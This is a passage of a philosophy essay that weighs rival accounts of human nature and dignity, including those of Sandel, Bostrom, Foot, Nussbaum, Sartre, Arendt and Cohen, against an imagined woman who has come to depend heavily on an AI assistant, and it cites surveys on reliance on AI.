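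The observation about the mile is useful for thinking about AI because it explains why Russell Impagliazzo would have preferred a person to find the proof about the exponential time hypothesis. The claim about chosen abilities is much harder to believe. A woman who decides at 30 to learn Portuguese has chosen that ability, and her conversations in Lisbon are still hers. Herissone-Kelly could say that she built on a talent for language she didn't choose, but his altered runner didn't choose the body he started with either. It seems better to ask whether the person is still doing what mattered to her, wherever the ability came from.

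### Sandel on gifts

The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes enhancement but rejects the argument from autonomy. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) says the deeper danger is a drive to mastery, the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit ourselves. He says this drive makes people forget that their talents are partly gifts and not wholly the result of their own efforts. Leo's warning about treating oneself as a project is similar. Sandel calls the sense of giftedness partly religious but thinks nonbelievers have reason to share it.

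Sandel starts by setting aside easier objections. Drug companies developed human growth hormone for children who lack it, but it also makes healthy children taller, and by 1996 about 40 percent of prescriptions were for uses that regulators hadn't approved. If only rich families could afford it, governments could subsidize it. If it started an arms race in which everyone paid to stay the same height relative to others, governments could tax the buyers and compensate the rest. Sandel thinks something would still be wrong with a society in which parents felt they had to buy healthy children a few more inches.

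Sandel gives three reasons that don't require belief in God. Parents who can't choose their children's traits learn humility, because they have to love someone they didn't design. People also escape blame for what they didn't choose. A coach can now criticize a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, but if players could choose their height, the coach might also criticize the player for being short. And successful people who know they were lucky have a reason to share with those who weren't. Sandel compares this to health insurance, in which healthy people pay for sick ones partly because nobody knows who will fall ill, and the healthy would leave if everyone knew.

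The point about blame applies well to AI. Once most of a company's lawyers use an AI system to remember every case, a lawyer who forgets one will have to explain why she wasn't using it, and forgetting will be treated as negligence instead of an ordinary human limit. That could be good for her clients, but she would find it hard to refuse the system, whatever she thought of it.

Sandel's point about solidarity is less convincing. Enhancement wouldn't abolish luck, because people would still owe their success to the parents who could pay for it and the scientists who invented it. Users of an AI model have even less reason to feel self-made, since the model was trained on the writing of millions of people who will never share in the profit. Sandel can reply that people often forget such debts, and he is surely right, but they forget their genetic luck as well.

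Sandel accepts medicine because, he says, curing a disease lets natural abilities flourish and so honors nature. This helps in deciding which limits to keep, but many cases are borderline. He mentions a drug that reverses ordinary age-related memory loss. Such a drug would cure no disease but would restore something people once had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* points out that a technology with both uses doesn't erase the difference between treatment and enhancement. But that difference doesn't settle whether a 75-year-old should take the drug, or let an AI remember names for him instead.

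### Buchanan and the mixed bag

Buchanan (2008), in *Human nature and enhancement*, thinks both sides of the enhancement debate should stop appealing to human nature. Human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, and he sees no reason to believe that trying to remove some of the bad would put the good at too much risk. He also rejects a possible objection that human nature is our only standard for what is good, so that changing it would leave us unable to judge the result. People already judge human nature by a standard that comes from somewhere else when they call cruelty a bad part of it. He concludes that appeals to human nature obscure the debate and that people could replace them with better arguments.

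In *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, Groll and Lott hold that whether a trait is part of our nature can matter to how we should act. The most likely way to defend this view is with an Aristotelian account, on which what is good for a living thing depends on what kind of thing it is.

Buchanan's argument doesn't weaken Leo's claim about dignity. If people's worth doesn't depend on their traits, bad traits don't reduce it. The argument does count against a general defense of human limits. Forgetting can help a couple get over a quarrel, but it can also make someone leave the gas on. Leo would have to defend each limit by what it does for love, conscience or relationship, which is the kind of better argument Buchanan asks for.

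### Bostrom and the dignity of posthumans

Bostrom accepts that dignity matters but denies that only humans in their present form can have it. He distinguishes dignity as moral status, in particular a right to basic respect that nobody can take away, from dignity as excellence, which people have to very different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both.

The bioethicist Leon Kass urged respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature" and predicted that mastering that nature would turn people into contented cows, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that nature's gifts include cancer, dementia and a tendency to commit murder, and that people are right to refuse them. He adds that the inhabitants of Huxley's world aren't posthuman, because their rulers deliberately stunted their minds, which is the opposite of what transhumanists want.

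He also points out that modern people might look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. They read, fly, talk to people on other continents and live about three times as long, yet they haven't lost their dignity. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* complains that when he writes elsewhere about dignity as a quality, he ignores the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's warnings against a posthuman world, though he draws on Kolnai's work. This criticism of how he uses Kolnai is fair, but it doesn't show that a posthuman would lack dignity.

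Leo's own principle supports Bostrom on this point. If dignity doesn't depend on abilities, people can't lose it by gaining new abilities. A woman with a memory implant has as much dignity as she had before the operation. Leo can still say that she misunderstood her worth if she got the implant to be worth more, or that the implant damaged her relationships, but he can't say it made her less of a person.

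Bostrom and Leo disagree more sharply about who else might have dignity. Bostrom says dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its origins. He wants laws that recognize everyone who needs recognition, "flesh or silicon". Western societies have extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to people who aren't white, and he sees no reason why including new kinds of beings should exclude anyone. Secular thinkers who restrict dignity to humans have to explain why origin should matter so much, and loyalty to the species, as Bernard Williams defends it, doesn't justify that restriction.

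Some critics fear that posthumans would see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery. Bostrom replies that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already enslave the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent this. However, hardly anyone thinks tall people matter more, while people do treat animals worse partly because they consider them less intelligent. If enhanced people or AI systems became much more intelligent than everyone else, the rest would be safer if those beings believed that worth doesn't depend on ability. Bostrom wants ordinary humans to keep their full status, but he suggests deciding separately the status of late-stage Alzheimer's patients, who would need that belief most. Leo's account includes them from the start.

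## One arrangement judged by rival accounts of human nature

If people keep their dignity however they live with AI, they can't decide how closely to live with it on the basis of dignity alone. They might be able to decide using other accounts of human nature, which are easiest to compare when each is applied to the same life.

### Irene's ten years

Irene, an imaginary woman of 54, buys fabric for a chain of furniture shops. Ten years ago she was $12,000 in debt, had high blood pressure without knowing it, and forgot birthdays. That year she began using an AI assistant.

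The assistant records what she sees and hears, with the consent of the people around her. When she meets someone, it tells her through an earpiece who the person is and what the two of them last talked about. It also drafts her messages. She approves about 60 a day, most in a couple of seconds, and changes two or three. It makes her routine choices, such as what she eats, when she sees a doctor, which invitations she accepts and how much she saves. She still decides whether to move house or change jobs, though the assistant picks the options she looks at.

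She now has $90,000 in savings and normal blood pressure, and she rates her life 8 out of 10, up from 5. But in the eighth year the service failed for a weekend. She missed two doses of her medicine, couldn't remember which street her sister lived on, and spent 40 minutes writing to her oldest friend, Dana, but never sent the message. She could no longer manage alone, at least not without months of practice.

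Suppose also that the company behind the assistant is honest and charges a flat fee, and that Irene would have stayed in debt and become seriously ill without AI. She is then well above her baseline in health, money and contentment. These generous assumptions remove the easy objections. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong has to explain what else a human life needs.

Irene is an extreme case of something fairly common. In late 2025 Anthropic had YouGov poll nearly 52,000 Americans, and The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that 56 percent feared losing the ability to think for themselves. About one in five of them said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow. Among people who, like Irene, weren't worried, about a third would feel the disruption. The poll can't show whether relying on AI makes people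 less worried about it or whether unworried people rely on it more.

Irene sets few of her own goals, but she is still the same person, belongs to the human lineage and has full dignity, so the accounts of humanity used in earlier cases don't settle the matter.

### A species essence

An essence of humanity would be a property that someone must have to be human. Philosophers have proposed reason, language, morality, humor and the knowledge that one will die. Gold shows why the idea is attractive. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which makes it gold and also explains why gold is yellow. A similar property in people would explain why they are alike, and would seem to give them all an equal claim to the same rights. To judge Irene's arrangement, one would only have to check whether she still had that property.

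The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1986 that variation, on which evolution depends, rules this out. A trait might happen to belong to all humans and nothing else, but this would be rare and temporary, and a child born without it would still be human. Species, unlike elements, also need a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that nitrogen could form in a world that had never contained any, whereas a species can exist only if it or a parent species existed just before.

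A defender of essences might instead propose a looser test, under which an animal is human if it has enough traits from a list. Hull rejected this too, on the grounds that biologists had tried to define species by which traits occur together and found that they could divide the same organisms into species in indefinitely many ways.

Hull's argument still allows that all humans descend from other humans, but that descent doesn't explain what people are like, and no assistant could take it from Irene. Hull also asked why people must be essentially the same to have rights. That is a fair question, since a country can give every resident the vote without first finding a property they all share.

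Language has become especially hard to defend as the essence of humanity. Descartes wrote in 1637 that no machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, but Irene's assistant does this for her about 60 times a day. If language were the essence of humanity, the assistant would have a better claim to it than a person who has never been able to speak. Irene can still speak and write, so she would pass even this test. Whether or not humans have an essence, she is as human as she was at 44, and this account gives her no reason to change how she lives.

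### Traits that most humans share

Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts Hull's argument against essences but thinks it doesn't apply to his own idea of human nature, the traits common among humans because of how their species evolved. This idea describes humans the way a field guide describes robins, by listing typical traits without defining the species. The traits include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, fear at unexpected noises and the care of children by both parents. No person needs to have all of them, and other animals can have some.

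Machery considers the complaint that this notion is human nature in name only, because it no longer defines humans, distinguishes them from other animals or describes what a normal human is like. He replies that it is still useful. If outgroup bias, the tendency to favor one's own group over others, belongs to human nature, then it is common and upbringing alone doesn't explain it, which is worth knowing for anyone who hopes to get rid of it.

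A second complaint is that evolution contributes to everything people do. People believe that water is wet only because they evolved a sense of touch, so perhaps that belief is part of human nature too. Machery answers that a trait is part of human nature only if it has an evolutionary history of its own. Human shame probably developed from an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and the great apes, whereas each person learns that water is wet. Even if everyone came to rely on an AI assistant as Irene does, the habit wouldn't become part of human nature in Machery's sense, because people would have learned it.

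Machery's account doesn't imply that Irene's arrangement is good or bad, and he doesn't intend it to. He says there is nothing wrong with lacking a trait that belongs to human nature. If most people recall their own past unaided because humans evolved that way, and Irene rarely does, it follows only that she is unusual. Whether she should change depends on whether people are better off recalling their own past, which is a separate question. Outgroup bias shows why the two questions are separate. If the assistant deletes a sneer about the new neighbors from one of Irene's messages, it makes her behavior slightly less typical of humans, but nobody should want the sneer restored.

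Lists of human traits in public debate usually contain value judgments. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked two groups how AI would change twelve "core" human traits and behaviors by 2035. For *Being Human in 2035*, the center invited more than 2,000 experts in technology, business, policy and academia. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 301 of them answered at least part of the questionnaire, and about 250 to 260 answered each multiple-choice question. The center acknowledges that they weren't a random sample. In July 2025 it asked a nationally representative panel of 1,005 US adults about the same traits, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, and published the results in *Methodology and topline findings* (2025).

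The table gives the percentages who expected mostly negative and mostly positive change. The others expected an even mixture or little change, or didn't know.

| Trait | Experts: negative / positive | US adults: negative / positive |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50 / 21 | 53 / 14 |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50 / 14 | 55 / 9 |
| Confidence in one's native abilities | 48 / 16 | 43 / 17 |
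| Trust in shared values and norms | 48 / 10 | 41 / 9 |
| Mental well-being | 45 / 14 | 42 / 12 |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45 / 12 | 49 / 8 |
| Individual agency | 44 / 29 | 49 / 11 |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39 / 18 | 42 / 9 |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36 / 27 | 53 / 10 |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29 / 42 | 38 / 24 |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30 / 40 | 48 / 16 |
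| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30 / 39 | 45 / 17 |

The public was pessimistic about all twelve traits, while the experts were hopeful about three. The experts were less gloomy than the center's summary suggests. *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) says that most of them expected mostly negative change in nine areas, but no more than 50 percent expected it for any one trait. On the overall effect on "the essence of being human", half of the experts and 41 percent of the public expected about equal changes for better and worse. These answers are forecasts, so they show what people fear losing but are poor evidence that they will lose it.

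Machery's field guide wouldn't contain a list like this. It leaves out outgroup bias and fear of noises, and it includes mental well-being, which is good by definition. Trust in shared values is good only if the values are. Somebody chose these twelve items because they seemed worth having. That is a sensible approach, but it means the choice has to be defended as a judgment about value.

The list doesn't settle Irene's case either. Her well-being has gone up, her confidence in her native abilities has surely gone down, and the list doesn't show how to weigh one against the other. The effect on her decision-making is ambiguous. Some of the experts expected AI to take over minor tasks and free people to think about important ones. Irene's decisions have certainly improved if we still count the ones she no longer makes as hers.

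A newer survey has the same difficulty. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 39 percent of Americans who use chatbots feel they are becoming overly dependent on them for answers. Each respondent had to decide how much dependence was too much.

### The human form of life

Philippa Foot tried to derive such a standard from the kind of creature a human is. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that people judge a human life much as they judge an oak. An oak with shallow roots is a poor oak, whatever anyone wants from it, because oaks need deep roots, though a cactus with the same roots might be doing well.

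Foot's best argument is that nobody can describe a living thing without some idea of its kind. Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, gives cell division as an example. In a bacterium it is reproduction, but in a condor or a human being it is part of growth and self-maintenance, though the process may look the same under a microscope. Statements such as "cats have four legs" describe a kind, and this one would remain true even if accidents had left most cats with three. A three-legged cat therefore has a defect. If such judgments about cats are legitimate, Foot thinks judgments about people can be too.

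Thompson adds that a species can have practical reason, the power to act on thoughts about what to do, just as it can have sight. Species could also differ in how they reason. In some possible species, appetite would set every goal and thought would only find the means. But Foot believes that a human who reasons well also acts on considerations of justice, kindness and prudence, even when they conflict with other things she wants.

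On this account, needing others is part of how humans live, so Irene isn't at fault for being unable to manage alone. Foot compared people who rely on promises with animals that hunt together, which can't suddenly start hunting like tigers. The problem is how Irene now reasons. The assistant moves money into her savings, which is prudent, and sends a kind note to a colleague whose father has died. She approved both because approving what the assistant suggests usually works out well, not because she was thinking about her old age or her colleague. Over ten years, most of her practical reasoning has shrunk to that single thought about means, and she has come to resemble a member of Thompson's other species.

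*Changing Our Nature* (2023) points out that Foot, Thompson and Rosalind Hursthouse all accept that human life can change. Hursthouse says that members of a species can develop a new characteristic way of going on. This makes it hard to say whether anything is wrong with Irene, because if nearly everyone lived like her a century from now, she might turn out to have been an early member of a changed form of life.

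Defenders can reply that a common condition isn't always a healthy one. Even if a ship's whole crew has scurvy, bleeding gums aren't part of the human form. *Changing Our Nature* argues that the standard at any time is what people then need to flourish, which can change over history without being a matter of choice. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't supply a test for telling a new form of life from a widespread defect. Thompson leaves a similar question open about an imaginary species that reasons for a while and then stops, since its period of reasoning might have been an illness.

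Knowing the human form takes more than counting how many people have a trait. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, argues against "exaggerated empiricism" about it. He thinks people know partly from the inside that, for instance, another person's need is a reason to help, and that at some level this confidence has no further ground. This protects Foot's view from Hull's evidence, which concerned what biologists can observe. But Irene also knows human life from the inside, and it seems fine to her. Foot could reply that someone who has stopped using a power is badly placed to notice its absence. That may be true of Irene, but the same kind of reply could be used to dismiss anyone who disagrees.

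So on this account Irene's dependence is acceptable, but her failure to use her reason is a defect. She could correct that and still keep the assistant if it told her only that a colleague's father had died, and she worked out for herself what to do.

### What she is able to do

Martha Nussbaum's account also descends from Aristotle, but she bases it on which lives people would judge, on reflection, to be fully human, rather than on biology. From this she derives a list of central capabilities, which are things a person must be able to do. The list includes health, play and control over one's surroundings. Practical reason and affiliation have a special place because they shape all the others. Practical reason is the ability to form a view of what is good and to reflect critically on one's plans. Affiliation is the ability to live with others, care about them and imagine their situation.

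Since the list openly rests on ethical judgment, Hull's argument doesn't affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what the concept of human nature contributes in that case. It may contribute very little, but Irene could use the list without the concept.

Nussbaum distinguishes having an ability from using it. A monk who fasts and a man who can't get food may eat equally little, but only the second lacks something society owes him. For adults, Nussbaum thinks governments should secure the ability and leave its use to each person. This is her best defense against the charge of bossiness. Nussbaum would want Irene to be able to choose her own dinner, but wouldn't let anyone make her do it.

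In one sense she can. A wheelchair user with a good chair and a ramp can get into the library, even though she couldn't without them. Similarly, Irene can put names to faces as long as the assistant works. For that sort of task, depending on the assistant need be no worse than depending on a pair of glasses.

Irene's assistant doesn't support practical reason in the way a wheelchair supports movement, because the wheelchair takes its user where she has decided to go, while the assistant usually decides for her. Even if it decided perfectly, it wouldn't give her the ability to decide. An assistant that set out the considerations on each side and left the decision to her might give her more of that ability than she had at 44, when she was too busy and too worried about money to think much about anything.

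The distinction between having an ability and using it is hard to maintain here because some abilities fade without use. The monk can still eat whenever he decides to end his fast, but after ten years of approving drafts, Irene discovered during the weekend when the service failed that she could no longer write a letter herself. If everyone respects her choice not to use an ability, she may lose it, and then she can no longer choose whether to use it.

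Nussbaum accepts that schools may make children practice, since their abilities as adults depend on it. Making a 54-year-old practice would be much harder to defend, and critics already call Nussbaum's account illiberal because it sets a norm below which people count as less than fully flourishing. But the company could do something between forcing Irene to practice and letting her ability disappear without telling her. It could warn her when she hadn't written anything herself for a month and offer a way to take tasks back one at a time. She would be free to ignore the warning.

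It is less clear how much practice she would need. Black Enterprise's *Those Most Reliant On AI Show Weaker Confidence In Their Own Thinking* describes a 2026 study in which 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada used AI for simulated office tasks. Those who edited, questioned or rejected its suggestions reported more confidence in their own reasoning and more ownership of their ideas than those who accepted them unchanged. If editing caused the difference, Irene might preserve her judgment by questioning and revising a few drafts a day. But people who are already confident may edit more, and being confident in one's reasoning doesn't mean the reasoning is good.

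Affiliation is a mixed case. Irene sees her friends more often than she did at 44, because the assistant arranges the visits and keeps track of their worries. But it also does much of the imagining that makes up this capability. She asks after Dana's knee because the assistant prompted her through the earpiece. Dana is still glad to be asked, and the question may well lead to a real conversation.

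Nussbaum sets thresholds for a human life, a fully human life and a good human life. Irene is plainly living a human life. Whether hers is fully human depends on whether she could regain her practical reason within a reasonable time, and nobody has tried to find out.

### Making oneself by acting

Jean-Paul Sartre denied that human nature exists. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, a 1945 lecture, he contrasted people with a paper knife, whose maker has to know what it is for before making it. Sartre thought nobody had designed people for a purpose, so they exist first and make themselves into something by what they do.

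Sartre's example was a student who had to choose during the war between staying with his mother, who lived for him, and leaving to join the Free French. Sartre argued that no doctrine could decide for him, and that asking for advice wouldn't spare him the choice, because people choose their advisers and usually know what kind of advice each will give. A student who consults a priest collaborating with the Germans has already made most of his decision.

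Sartre would therefore say that Irene is still free, because she chooses her adviser again every morning. He would object to how she excuses herself. When Dana was hurt that Irene had missed her sixtieth birthday party, Irene explained that the assistant had declined the invitation because of an early meeting. Sartre would call this excuse bad faith, which means pretending to oneself that one had no choice, because Irene chose to let the assistant decline things for her and so was responsible for declining.

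Hannah Arendt also doubted that people could define their own nature, but she put less weight on private choice and more on what happens between people. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she argued that people reveal who they are by speaking and acting among others, while a list of their talents and faults describes only what they are. She connected such action with birth, because each newcomer can start something nobody could have predicted.

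For Arendt, it matters which tasks Irene hands over. Arendt regarded the daily upkeep of life as labor, which leaves nothing lasting behind, so an assistant that orders the groceries takes little from Irene that Arendt valued. Handing over her messages takes away more. The assistant predicts what Irene would write from her past messages, which by now are mostly its own drafts. Each message sounds like her, but an unexpected apology or a joke that might fail is not the most likely thing for her to say, so the better the assistant gets at predicting Irene, the less chance Dana has of hearing anything new from her.

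Critics could object that this asks too much. Long before AI, people lived by routine, sent cards with printed verses and let secretaries answer their mail, and they were no less themselves for it. Arendt's defenders can accept this and reply that what matters is how much of their lives people handle this way, since an executive whose secretary wrote to his suppliers still wrote to his wife himself.

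A sharper objection is that Irene made herself too, by choosing this life. A nun who vows obedience hands over far more decisions than Irene has, and few people would say the nun has failed to be someone. But a novice spends years finding out what the vow involves before she takes it in front of other people. Irene never chose her arrangement as a whole. She accepted a reminder service, then a drafting feature, then automatic savings, and she never had to ask whether she wanted all of it.

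That suggests she would need to look at the whole arrangement, decide whether she wants it, and then stop blaming the assistant. On Arendt's view, she should also speak for herself to anyone waiting to hear from her in particular.

### Keeping what is already there

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, defended a kind of conservatism that needs no theory of human nature. In "Rescuing Conservatism", an essay published in 2011 after his death, he argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Most people wouldn't destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, though they should if value were only a quantity to increase. Cohen thought this showed that people value the particular thing as well as the amount of value it contains. He also defended personal attachments, such as his own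 to a pencil eraser he had used for most of his career.

Before the assistant, Irene wrote to Dana every few weeks. Her letters were late and rambling, and she often forgot to answer Dana's questions. The messages that replaced them are punctual and considerate, and judged one at a time, they may be better. Cohen could still regret the change because a valuable correspondence that had gone on for 25 years is gone. That regret doesn't require showing that the old letters were good letters, that writing them was natural, or that humans are essentially writers.

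The standard complaint against conservatism is that it protects whatever exists, including bad things that suit the people in charge. Cohen answered that he wanted to conserve what has value, and injustice has none. Neither did Irene's untreated blood pressure, though it had existed for years. The reason to keep something can also be outweighed by a stronger reason.

An odder consequence of his view is that the principle that counted against the arrangement when Irene was 44 gives it some protection now that she has lived with the assistant for ten years. The arrangement has produced valuable things, such as a record of her mother's last summer and a Thursday walk with a neighbor she would never have called. Removing the assistant to restore the old Irene would destroy them. It also wouldn't bring back the correspondence, since any new letters she wrote would be different ones.

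This seems more like a warning about when to apply Cohen's view than a flaw in it. People who want to protect something from AI have to notice it while they still have it. Irene still has Dana, who is 60 and keeps the old letters in a drawer.

### What each account would change

| Account | Judgment of Irene's life | Changes it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Species essence | She is fully human | None |
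| Machery's shared traits | She is unusual, which is neither good nor bad | None without a further value |
| Foot and Thompson | Her dependence is acceptable, but her practical reason is idle | She weighs the reasons herself when a choice affects other people or her own future |
| Nussbaum | Her practical reason may be below the threshold; her affiliation is mixed | The assistant sets out options and waits, and she has a workable way to take tasks back |
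| Sartre and Arendt | She is still responsible, but is mostly absent from what she says to others | She decides on the arrangement as a whole and speaks for herself to people close to her |
| Cohen | She lost something valuable at the start and has gained things worth keeping since | She protects the friendships and habits that remain and dismantles nothing hastily |

The change with the widest support is for Irene to write to Dana herself. This would exercise the kind of reasoning Foot describes and the concern for others that Nussbaum calls affiliation. Dana would hear from Irene in Arendt's sense, and Irene would be looking after a friendship that Cohen would want her to keep. Foot and Nussbaum both draw on Aristotle, so their agreement means less than it seems to, but Arendt and Cohen start from quite different premises.

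Foot, Nussbaum and Sartre would also give Irene reason to have the assistant stop before choices that matter, tell her what is at stake and let her decide. Nussbaum would support a yearly trial week without the assistant because it would show whether Irene could still cope, and Sartre would support it because she would then be choosing the assistant with some idea of the alternative. Someone would have to make sure she took her medicine that week. None of the six accounts gives her a reason to take back the job of remembering her pills, the electricity bill or her customers' names.

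These changes have drawbacks. Writing three of her 60 daily messages herself, at ten minutes each, would take her half an hour a day. Some of the messages would be clumsy, and sooner or later one would hurt somebody. Black Enterprise quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that it "might be worth being less efficient for practice". He compares this to lifting weights by hand when easier ways exist. The comparison suits Nussbaum's reason for the change better than Arendt's or Cohen's. Writing to Dana is good practice, but Irene would have reason to do it even if it didn't make her a better letter writer.

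The accounts disagree again if Irene tries all this for a year and doesn't like it. Suppose that by then she can write to Dana well but finds that it makes her anxious, so she thinks it over, tells Dana, and hands the job back to the assistant. Nussbaum wouldn't object, because Irene has the ability and has chosen not to use it. Sartre wouldn't object either, as long as she called it her own decision. Foot would probably still think the friendship was going less well than a human friendship can, and Cohen would be sorry about the letters.
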